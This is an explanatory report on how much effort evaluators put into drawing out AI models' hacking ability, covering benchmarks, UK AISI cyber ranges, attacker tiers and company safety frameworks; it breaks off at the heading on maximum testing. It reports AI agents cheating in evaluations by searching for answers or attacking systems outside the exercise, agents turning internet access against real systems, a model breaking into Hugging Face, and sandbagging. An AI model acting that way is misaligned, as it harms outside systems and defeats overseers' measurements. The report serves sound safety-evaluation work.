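# How much effort to put into drawing out an AI model's hacking ability, and whether to match it to the attacker

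## What elicitation effort is and why the assumed attacker matters

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the government institutes that check their work, test how well each new model can attack computer systems. The score depends on both the model and how much work the testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, longer runs or further training. Elicitation effort is the money, computing time, skill and calendar time this work takes. Researchers and rules differ on how much effort to require. Some match it to what a plausible attacker could put in, while others require as much as the evaluator can manage.

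The amount of elicitation effort matters because the same model can get very different scores on the same test. In CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), a model gets a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and has to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives two results for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 of model use per flaw, it succeeded on 28.9% of them. With the limit lifted and thirty tries at each program, it succeeded on 66.7%, at a cost of about $45 per task. Each try cost about $1.50 on average, less than the old limit, so most of the gain probably came from repeated tries rather than longer runs.

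Developers use such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, whether to release it and who may use which functions. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for cyber risk in its safety framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the public version has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check before they can use its cyber functions. A developer who sees 28.9% where a better-funded attacker would get 66.7% may choose safeguards that are too weak. Reporting a lower ability than the model has because the test drew too little out of it is called under-elicitation.

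### The tests, and why a score is a lower bound

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag tasks, which come from a long-running type of hacking competition described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). Each task is a security puzzle in a field such as cryptography, web security or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Solving the puzzle reveals a hidden string, the flag, which serves as proof of the solution. In one puzzle that Anthropic used, the model had to analyse recorded network traffic, extract a piece of malware from it, then decompile and decrypt the malware. The model took 38 minutes on this task, which Anthropic estimated would take a skilled person at least an hour.

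A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network where evaluators can test a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs several. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes two of them: a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

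Unlike real networks, puzzles and ranges are resettable targets, which means a tester can attack them repeatedly from the same starting state. A company's live network may lock an account or raise an alarm after the first clumsy try, whereas AISI acknowledges that the ranges it used to test Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Some real targets can also be reset. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can crash it on their own machine as often as they like, and CyberGym's tasks resemble that situation.

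A score on any of these tests is a lower bound on the model's capability, because evaluators try only a few of the possible elicitation methods, and a better one may exist that nobody has thought of yet. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure has many possible explanations. A common one is that the token budget, the cap on how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write in one attempt, was too small. A human expert needs about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Under the 2.5 million token cap that AISI used for its narrower tasks, every model would have scored zero on the range, whatever its skill.

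The bound holds only if the model got its score without cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers an AISI study of five models that searched for answers online, attacked systems outside the exercise or broke other rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. A flag obtained that way overstates the ability the puzzle was supposed to measure. The bound also applies to the test as the evaluators built it, including any mistakes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error on Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI still regards the results as showing minimum capabilities. This is fair for Zero Energy itself,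 but the results don't establish a minimum for what the same models would do against a company with a security team watching.

### The kinds of effort and what each one costs

Different kinds of elicitation effort require different resources. An attacker may have plenty of money but no machine-learning staff, or great skill but no access to the model's internals.

Using a larger token budget takes money and time but hardly any skill, and ordinary paid access to a model is enough. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. But ordinary access comes with the developer's safeguards and monitoring. AISI ran these tests with the safeguards switched off, so an attacker would also need the skill to get around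 them.

More attempts also cost mainly money, since they can run in parallel and need not take longer. Evaluators report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k. With Sonnet 4.5's 28.9% as p and thirty attempts, the formula gives more than 99.9%, but Anthropic measured 66.7%. This is probably because the model solves some tasks on most tries and others almost never, and repetition helps little with the second group. Repeated attempts also require that the target can be reset and that the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy when there is a flag but may not be in a real intrusion.

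For an attacker on a budget, cost per success is often the more useful number. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, so its cost per success is the average cost of a run. A model that cost the same per run but succeeded one time in four would cost four times as much per success.

Improving prompts costs less money than any other kind of elicitation effort, and anyone who can prompt the model can do it, but it takes patience and some sense of how the model goes wrong. In a competition that Petrov and Volkov ran for AI systems, one entrant kept adjusting his instructions so that the model would stop guessing flags from their likely wording, inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and use the tools it handled best.

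A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Building one takes programming and security knowledge but no special access to the model. In the same competition, one team spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold and another spent 17 hours adapting existing software, and both solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The puzzles were too easy to separate the leading teams, so the tie may be poor evidence of how much the extra hours helped. A weaker model can depend heavily on its tools. Anthropic found that its older model Sonnet 3.5 could complete a simulated network attack only with a toolkit that handled the technical details, while Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in some trials with a plain command line. Once somebody publishes such a toolkit, others can use it with much less effort than it took to build.

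Evaluators sometimes have to withhold a tool that an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents (models that act on their own through tools) internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access.

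Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task. It requires data, computing time, machine-learning skill and, above all, access that most users of a commercial model lack. The user needs either the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or a service through which the developer allows further training. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, describes a range of arrangements, from weights that only vetted researchers receive to weights that anyone can download. When anyone can download the weights, access is no longer an obstacle, and users can easily remove the filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, as Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* observes. The institute thinks the data will often be affordable too, and gives 1,000 samples of the task as an illustration. That figure is an estimate not based on an experiment, and the institute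 expects the effort to vary widely from task to task.

Expert iteration is the most labour-intensive kind. Specialists study failed runs, work out what stopped the model, change the prompts or the scaffold, and try again for days or weeks. Petrov and Volkov cite a team that spent five weeks doing this on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and reached 92%, where earlier work had reported at most 40%. Most of the money goes to specialists, who are scarce. An expert can also steer the model while it works. AISI did not try this on Zero Energy but expects it could improve the results.

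### Attacker tiers

The same model can therefore be more useful to some attackers than to others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes this to what each attacker already has. A state or criminal organisation starts with staff, money and infrastructure, and the model supplies some of what is still missing, while a novice is missing much more. The paper calls for tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model.

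Evaluators group attackers by money, skill, time and access into classes called attacker tiers. One widely available scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how to stop thieves from copying a model. The scale has five levels of operational capacity (OC), each describing the most that a single operation could draw on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

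| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
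| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target, except for insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

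RAND developed the levels in consultation with experts and acknowledges that they are rough. They are thresholds on a continuum, and they combine funding, expertise, workforce and access into a single ranking. That ranking fits the third level poorly, because the level includes the lone insider, who has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but may already have the access that the syndicate lacks. The budgets also need careful interpretation, because a state reuses tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than the full price suggests.

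RAND designed the scale for theft, and it doesn't say how much of the budget an attacker would spend on an AI model, so evaluators have to assume a share. At OC4, $10 million across 100 people is $100,000 each for the year, which leaves little for computing if it has to cover wages. Even an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which at 15.4 hours each would take little more than three days one after another. That attacker would probably lack a version of the model without safeguards, and the skill to turn a result on a test range into an attack on a defended network.

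A single capability can also belong to more than one tier. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that developers write threat profiles, each naming an attacker, the steps towards a harm and the model's part in them. In its example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might use the automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and the draft treats these as two distinct profiles.

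Matched elicitation means putting in as much effort as a specified kind of attacker plausibly could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company policies partly on whether they justify such a match. Maximum elicitation means applying the strongest elicitation the evaluator can manage, regardless of the assumed attacker. Matching an OC1 attacker takes far less effort than this maximum, but matching an OC5 attacker would take more, because no evaluator is likely to put 1,000 specialists on one model for years.

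## What written rules and company policies ask of evaluators

Most written rules for evaluators combine matched elicitation, in which the test approximates the abilities of a described attacker, with maximum elicitation, which uses the strongest techniques available. For many attackers the two approaches lead to much the same test, but they lead to different tests when the attacker is much weaker or much stronger than the evaluator.

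Companies write most of these rules for themselves, in documents they usually call safety frameworks. Some of the wording now carries legal weight. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, a developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risks can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. If a company words its promise about elicitation vaguely, it is less likely to break that promise, and a regulator will find the promise harder to enforce.

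### Whose abilities the test should approximate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI writes that its evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from a model. A threat model is an account of who might misuse the model, how, and with what result. OpenAI says its evaluators should use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses a test question on safety grounds, because these measures approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". OpenAI therefore matches its elicitation to the best-equipped attackers it expects, which comes close to maximum elicitation in settings and scaffolding.

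OpenAI describes the aim differently in the document's introduction. There, evaluators measure "the full extent of model capabilities", without reference to an attacker, and their elicitation should detect whether a model has reached the levels that trigger safeguards. These aims imply different stopping points. An evaluator who only has to detect a level can stop as soon as the model reaches it. An evaluator matching an adversary stops once the test has had as much effort as that adversary could put in. An evaluator measuring the full extent of a capability has no obvious reason to stop.

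OpenAI does not specify who the adversary is for cyber attacks, though much depends on this. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons do specify the user. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, create known threats. It can reach the higher Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

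The cyber thresholds describe only what the model does. A model reaches High if it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. It reaches Critical if it finds previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them without human help, or if it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The closest mention of an attacker is in the description of possible harms, which refers to "unilateral actors", a term that could mean a lone hacker or a state.

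OpenAI must have a more specific attacker in mind, because it tracks a risk only if the same threat actor could not have produced the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. But the framework does not specify a cyber attacker's skills, staff or budget, so outsiders cannot tell from it alone whether a given test matched one. The size of the harm does not identify the attacker either. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Today that suggests a well-funded attacker, but a sufficiently capable model might enable a poorer one to cause the same harm.

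The EU's Code of Practice includes both standards in Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter. Signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation and to matching the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario. They also commit to matching the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its tools and scaffold.

Whether these demands can conflict depends on what "match" means. State-of-the-art elicitation may include fine-tuning and a scaffold that specialists spent weeks on. A novice attacker at RAND's lowest level, with $1,000 and a few days, has neither. An evaluator cannot satisfy both demands in one test if matching means equalling this attacker, but can if it means doing at least as well, by using the stronger method. The second reading makes more sense, since the appendix is meant to prevent under-elicitation. It also covers the expected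 context of use, because the evaluator supplies the attacker's larger set of tools where ordinary customers would give the model fewer.

Reading the demands as minimums leaves two difficulties. First, a leading state agency may be better at elicitation than anyone who publishes on the subject, so even a state-of-the-art test might not match it. Second, when the attacker is a novice, the evaluator still has to interpret the result. If a model completes an attack only after specialists have fine-tuned it, the test may be as strong as the Code requires, but it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. A developer who chose safeguards for the novice scenario from that score alone would be assuming a more capable attacker than the scenario describes.

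### Which techniques, and with what access

The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes the clearest call for maximum elicitation. Practice 4.1 of its draft guidance recommends that developers "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, by fine-tuning, or by other means. That sentence sets no limit on the effort and doesn't mention an attacker. But the guidance is voluntary, and the institute issued it in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment. It rests partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked the same month. The institute also expects practice to vary with the developer's size and resources.

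Microsoft took a similar approach to techniques in its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework. Its evaluators should fine-tune a model on the capability being tested, or improve its prompts and scaffold, and may connect it to whatever tools raise its performance most. In its own framework that year, Google DeepMind instead sought to give models the scaffolding and other additions that people building systems on them would probably use. This can produce the same test as matching an attacker, since a commercial developer and a criminal may well use the same public scaffold, but it would miss a tool that only attackers have a reason to build.

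OpenAI asks its evaluators to adapt their methods to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI also reassesses a model if it later releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, unless the old assessment still reasonably applies.

OpenAI's elicitation rule is adequate only if its security prevents theft of the model's weights. An attacker who steals the weights can fine-tune a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the attackers most able to steal them, at the top of RAND's scale, are also the ones most able to train a model well. OpenAI addresses this danger separately, by requiring stronger security controls for models at the High level.

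Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at least before its third version, started from the opposite assumption. It required evaluators to treat jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and stolen weights as real possibilities, and so to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. Evaluators also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. For a model with closed weights, this is more demanding than OpenAI's rule, though OpenAI's evaluators also account for jailbreaks by using a version that rarely refuses. The remaining difference is training on the task itself, which Anthropic's evaluators had to consider for every model, whereas OpenAI's example calls for it only before a release of weights.

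### When the attacker has more than the evaluator

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists the difficulty of imitating attackers among the main unsolved problems. An organisation testing a model may be unable to match an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and a realistic imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical.

After its recommendation on maximising performance, the institute says that if evaluators put in a different amount of effort from what an attacker could, they should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". Evaluators therefore first do as well as they can, whoever the attacker is, and consider the attacker only when they interpret the score. The institute was probably thinking of attackers who could put in more effort than the evaluators, but the recommendation also covers those who could put in less. After a well-funded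 test, an evaluator could use it to argue that a lone amateur would get less out of the model.

The draft gives no method for making this adjustment in capability tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does offer some methods for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past a system's safeguards. Under Practice 4.2, developers should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less, developers can compensate by giving it other resources or more access to the model, or by dividing a complex task into parts. If the team works on a substitute task instead of the real harm, that task should be at least as easy as causing the harm.

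Evaluators could borrow these methods for capability tests. On a 32-step attack range, for example, they could start the model at step 20 and see whether it can finish, instead of paying for the extra attempts that a rich attacker would need to get that far. But a model that can do each part separately may still fail to complete the whole attack, so success on the parts can overstate what it can do alone. Those results may be a fair estimate for an attacker whose staff can carry the work from one part to the next.

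Anthropic and Microsoft both let evaluators use fewer resources than an attacker would, provided the evaluators can estimate from their results what more resources would achieve. In the same early versions of its policy, Anthropic wanted to show that its researchers, given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. Microsoft wrote that evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they use to those available to the actors in the relevant threat models.

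Extrapolating beyond the tested range requires results at several levels of effort, because evaluators can't tell from a single score how fast performance rises. Even two scores may not be enough. Anthropic's two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, one under the $2 limit and one with thirty tries, would fit either a curve that levels off soon afterwards or one that keeps rising to three hundred tries. Neither company's framework gave a formula for the extrapolation or said how far beyond the tested range it could go.

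OpenAI deals with the limits of elicitation mainly by qualifying its results. It regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but doesn't explain how or say how large an allowance it makes.

OpenAI is more specific about sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it would under real conditions. If a model does this, OpenAI suggests either finding a way to elicit the hidden ability or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Evaluators could also replace a measured score with a higher estimate to account for an attacker's extra resources, but OpenAI does not propose this.

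SaferAI sets a stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For full marks on elicitation, a company must justify why its tests would draw out at least as much as any likely attacker could with its own resources, so that the result is an upper bound. This is compatible with OpenAI's description of its results as a lower bound, because the two bounds apply to different things. A test that uses more effort than a small criminal group could manage gives an upper bound on what that group could get from the model at the time. It gives only a lower bound on the most the model can do, and therefore on what the group might achieve next year with better tools. The upper bound also assumes that the evaluators missed no simple trick that the group would find, and nobody can prove that by spending more money.

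### When to spend the effort, and how often

Thorough elicitation takes a lot of effort, so both OpenAI and the U.S. AI Safety Institute have evaluators begin with tests that take less. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or tests by outside organisations. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because of the pace of releases, and it uses deep dives to check those tests periodically.

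The U.S. draft recommends a similar order. Developers can use inexpensive tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and move to costlier, more precise ones if the first results are inconclusive or point to a risk.

This arrangement relies on low scores, the weakest evidence a capability test produces. A failure caused by a small token budget or a poor scaffold could end the assessment before any specialist has worked on the model. OpenAI can avoid this by applying section 3.1 in full to the automated tests, and it seems to intend this, since the section is worded to cover its evaluations in general. But OpenAI automated the tests for speed, and using the best available scaffolds and long runs makes them slower and more expensive.

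A low score also goes out of date. OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", without a schedule. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic tied new evaluations to both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and the South Korean company Naver chose to evaluate every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Of these, Microsoft's schedule deals most directly with elicitation, because it requires a new test even if the model hasn't changed.

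OpenAI's wording may soon be out of date. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, and to a test in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

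In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before an update. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rates the model Critical under the framework and links to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's later publications cover related subjects. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company is working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before they continue a major training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers containment during research, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards at release. A third version of the Preparedness Framework doesn't appear to have come out, so section 3.1 is probably still the company's rule on elicitation.

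### How twelve companies scored

SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. For elicitation, it checked whether each company justifies that its methods are comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. This criterion makes up 30% of a subsection on monitoring risk. Evaluation frequency makes up 25%, the treatment of improvements made after training, such as new scaffolds, makes up 15%, and checks by third parties make up the rest. The table gives the scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* on the three criteria most directly about elicitation.

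| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Evaluation frequency | Improvements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
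| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI ranked first on elicitation for describing several strategies "with nuance and expertise". Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero because they showed no awareness that elicitation should match what attackers can do.

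The gap between 90% and 75% is hard to justify from the wording alone. Section 3.1 of OpenAI's framework contains no quantities either, and OpenAI doesn't say which cyber attacker's abilities it intends to match. Microsoft and Anthropic at least committed to extrapolating to the attacker's resources, which is closer to the criterion. OpenAI's list of techniques is more specific, and that seems to have counted for more. SaferAI acknowledges that its scoring involves judgement and assesses whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

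OpenAI's zero for frequency matters as much as its 90%. The company says that any single elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, yet its framework sets no fixed date for the next one. Naver's evaluations are frequent, but it gives no reason to think that any of them would match an attacker.

These scores cover only written policies. Companies may do more or less than their policies say, and their published assessments are better evidence of what they do. The policies also change, so SaferAI's 75% for Anthropic may not apply to the current one. SaferAI graded a version that Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026.

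SaferAI also uses both standards in its own criteria. A company earns marks for elicitation by matching potential attackers, and marks for frequency by regularly repeating its evaluations "with maximal elicitation". The study doesn't discuss what a company should do if the two standards differ. Multiplying the weights at each level of the scoring system shows that the matching criterion is worth 1.5% of a company's total score, so a company could go from zero to full marks on it and hardly move in the ranking.

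### Budgets and stopping points

None of these texts specifies how many dollars, tokens, attempts or hours of specialist work a developer would need to match each tier of attacker, such as a criminal group. None of them adopts RAND's levels for this purpose, and an evaluator who did would still have to assume what share of its budget the attacker spends on AI.

The omission matters less for repeated attempts than for specialist time. Anthropic's thirty-try runs on CyberGym cost about $45 per task. The $1,000 budget at RAND's lowest level would cover 22 tasks, and the $10,000 at the next level would cover 222. An attacker targeting one program could afford thirty tries at either level, so an evaluator would have little reason to impose the $2 limit even when matching the poorest attacker. But an amateur with a few days to spare could not put five weeks of work into prompts and scaffolds, while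 a group of ten professionals easily could. Without an agreed figure, two evaluators could both claim to have matched the same criminal group after investing very different amounts of specialist time.

OpenAI's framework also doesn't say how often a model must succeed to meet its High threshold, which refers to a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. One success in thirty attempts may be all an attacker needs against a target that can be reset between attempts, but that rate would be worth much less against a defended network. OpenAI sets cut-off scores for its automated tests in advance but does not list them in the framework.

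Under a rule that asks for maximum elicitation, evaluators don't have to assume a budget for the attacker, but they still have to decide when to stop, because they could always try another prompt. OpenAI's reference to the best scaffolds presently available helps somewhat, since evaluators can compare their scaffold with published ones. It is less clear whether "available" includes scaffolds that other companies keep private, or one that OpenAI's own engineers could build in a month.

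If evaluators reported how much effort went into a test, readers could judge these choices for themselves, but the rules call for little such reporting. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where necessary, but doesn't mention elicitation effort. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers record each capability evaluation in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, including prompts and settings. A reader could work out the token budget from such a record, but not how many weeks the staff spent finding the prompts. For red-teaming, the institute does recommend that developers record the team's expertise, resources, access and time.

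The same draft comes closest to reporting by attacker tier, because it has developers list the tasks they used to evaluate each threat profile and the results. A developer with separate profiles for a criminal organisation and a state would then have separate results for each, and could state beside each result how the effort in the test compared with the effort that attacker could make.

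## The arguments for matching the attacker and for always testing at the maximum

Almost any attacker can afford a larger token budget and repeated tries, so matched and maximum elicitation differ mainly in how much specialist work and fine-tuning they involve. An evaluator has to decide whether to spend weeks raising a model's score when the attacker in question probably couldn't do the same. Researchers have given good reasons for both answers, and few hold either without exceptions.

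### Reasons to match the attacker

Risk depends on what real attackers do, and a capability score covers only part of that. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both at Cisco, base this argument on the usual steps of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the harm it would do. A benchmark helps with the first step and part of the second. To finish the second, an analyst needs to know whether attackers would adopt the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. They conclude that evaluators should model realistic attackers and compare the AI model with the tools those attackers already have.

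Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test shows how far a score and a risk estimate can differ. They wrote 100 requests an attacker might put to a chatbot during an intrusion, and three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 answered correctly a little over half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third of the time. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques but didn't enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. They also point out that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, although models could already write convincing emails. This is probably because phishers had never been limited by the difficulty of writing the emails.

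Critics can reply that nobody predicts attackers' choices reliably, and that a capability that looks impractical may become practical when technology or circumstances change. On this view, evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise this objection and answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is reasonable for an academic choosing what to study, but less so for a developer who must choose safeguards for a specific model. Their paper also shows how quickly assumptions about attackers can become outdated. In January 2025 they thought AI agents often took immense skill to build, and later that year Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 could complete some simulated network attacks with a plain command line.

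A second reason for matching is that evaluators learn little about what criminals could do from a result only a state could reproduce. CSIS compares the attacker's existing resources to rungs on a ladder towards a particular harm, with the model supplying some of the missing ones. Evaluators who fine-tune the model and build an elaborate scaffold add rungs that a criminal may lack.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they run any tests. The description covers six attributes, including money, time and skill with AI, and evaluators match their elicitation to that skill. For a basic user they might only try prompts that get around the safeguards, while for an expert they might add fine-tuning, systematic prompt improvement and a scaffold.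 One of Zhang's sample profiles is a five-person criminal group with between $50,000 and $1 million and no more than a week. It can build software around a model but can't retrain it. Such a group could pay for hundreds of runs on a range like Zero Energy but couldn't spend five weeks building a scaffold, and RAND's single ranking would hide this difference between its money and its time.

If a model does badly on a maximum test, however, criminals with less skill than the evaluators will probably fail with it too. The inference isn't certain, and Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. But a low score is still better evidence when evaluators have put in more effort. If the model scores high, evaluators don't yet know whether criminals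 could do as well with it, and they can repeat the test with less help.

Some researchers also worry that a success may reflect a human's skill rather than the model's. In the extreme case, a specialist could write the whole attack into the prompt, and the model would only have to type it out. To avoid this, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, let their simulated attackers improve an agent using only the model itself and feedback from the tasks. They argue that outside knowledge would make it unclear whether the model had contributed to the risk, and they compare this to the question of causation in liability law.

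An evaluator can limit outside help without testing less. Wei and colleagues think most assessments are too static. They raised an agent's success on puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% over its starting level, using eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. An evaluator matching an attacker with just that much computing would still have to do more than run the model once with its standard settings.

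The worry about credit is also weaker when the attacker employs experts. The useful comparison is then between what the group achieves with and without the model, as CSIS proposes. If its specialists would need six months alone and one month with the model, the model has saved them five months, whoever wrote the prompts. Zhang goes further and suggests that evaluators give the model hints on any step the attacker could do unaided, so that failing that step doesn't hide how much the model could help with others.

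Evaluators can also distinguish general help from disguised answers. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, recommended in its elicitation guidelines (2024) that evaluators improve the model on one set of tasks and score it on another. If a scaffold raises the score on tasks its builder never saw, the builder can't have written the solutions into it.

The last argument for matching is that evaluators' time is scarce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the goal of elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. It calls putting in more effort than the attacker would "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". A specialist who spends another month drawing out a model's hacking ability can't spend that month on its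 safeguards. The paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

This argument depends on how much a thorough test costs. METR (2024), in a protocol that accompanied its elicitation guidelines, budgeted a few million dollars and about a month's work by a small team, which it considered cheap compared with training a leading model. Evaluators can also draw on outsiders' work through open competitions. Petrov and Volkov propose these because many earlier evaluations reported low scores that later teams easily beat, through accumulated know-how, extra effort or luck. But a competition is harder to arrange before release, because the developer would have to give outsiders a version of the model with weak safeguards or none.

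### Reasons to test at the maximum

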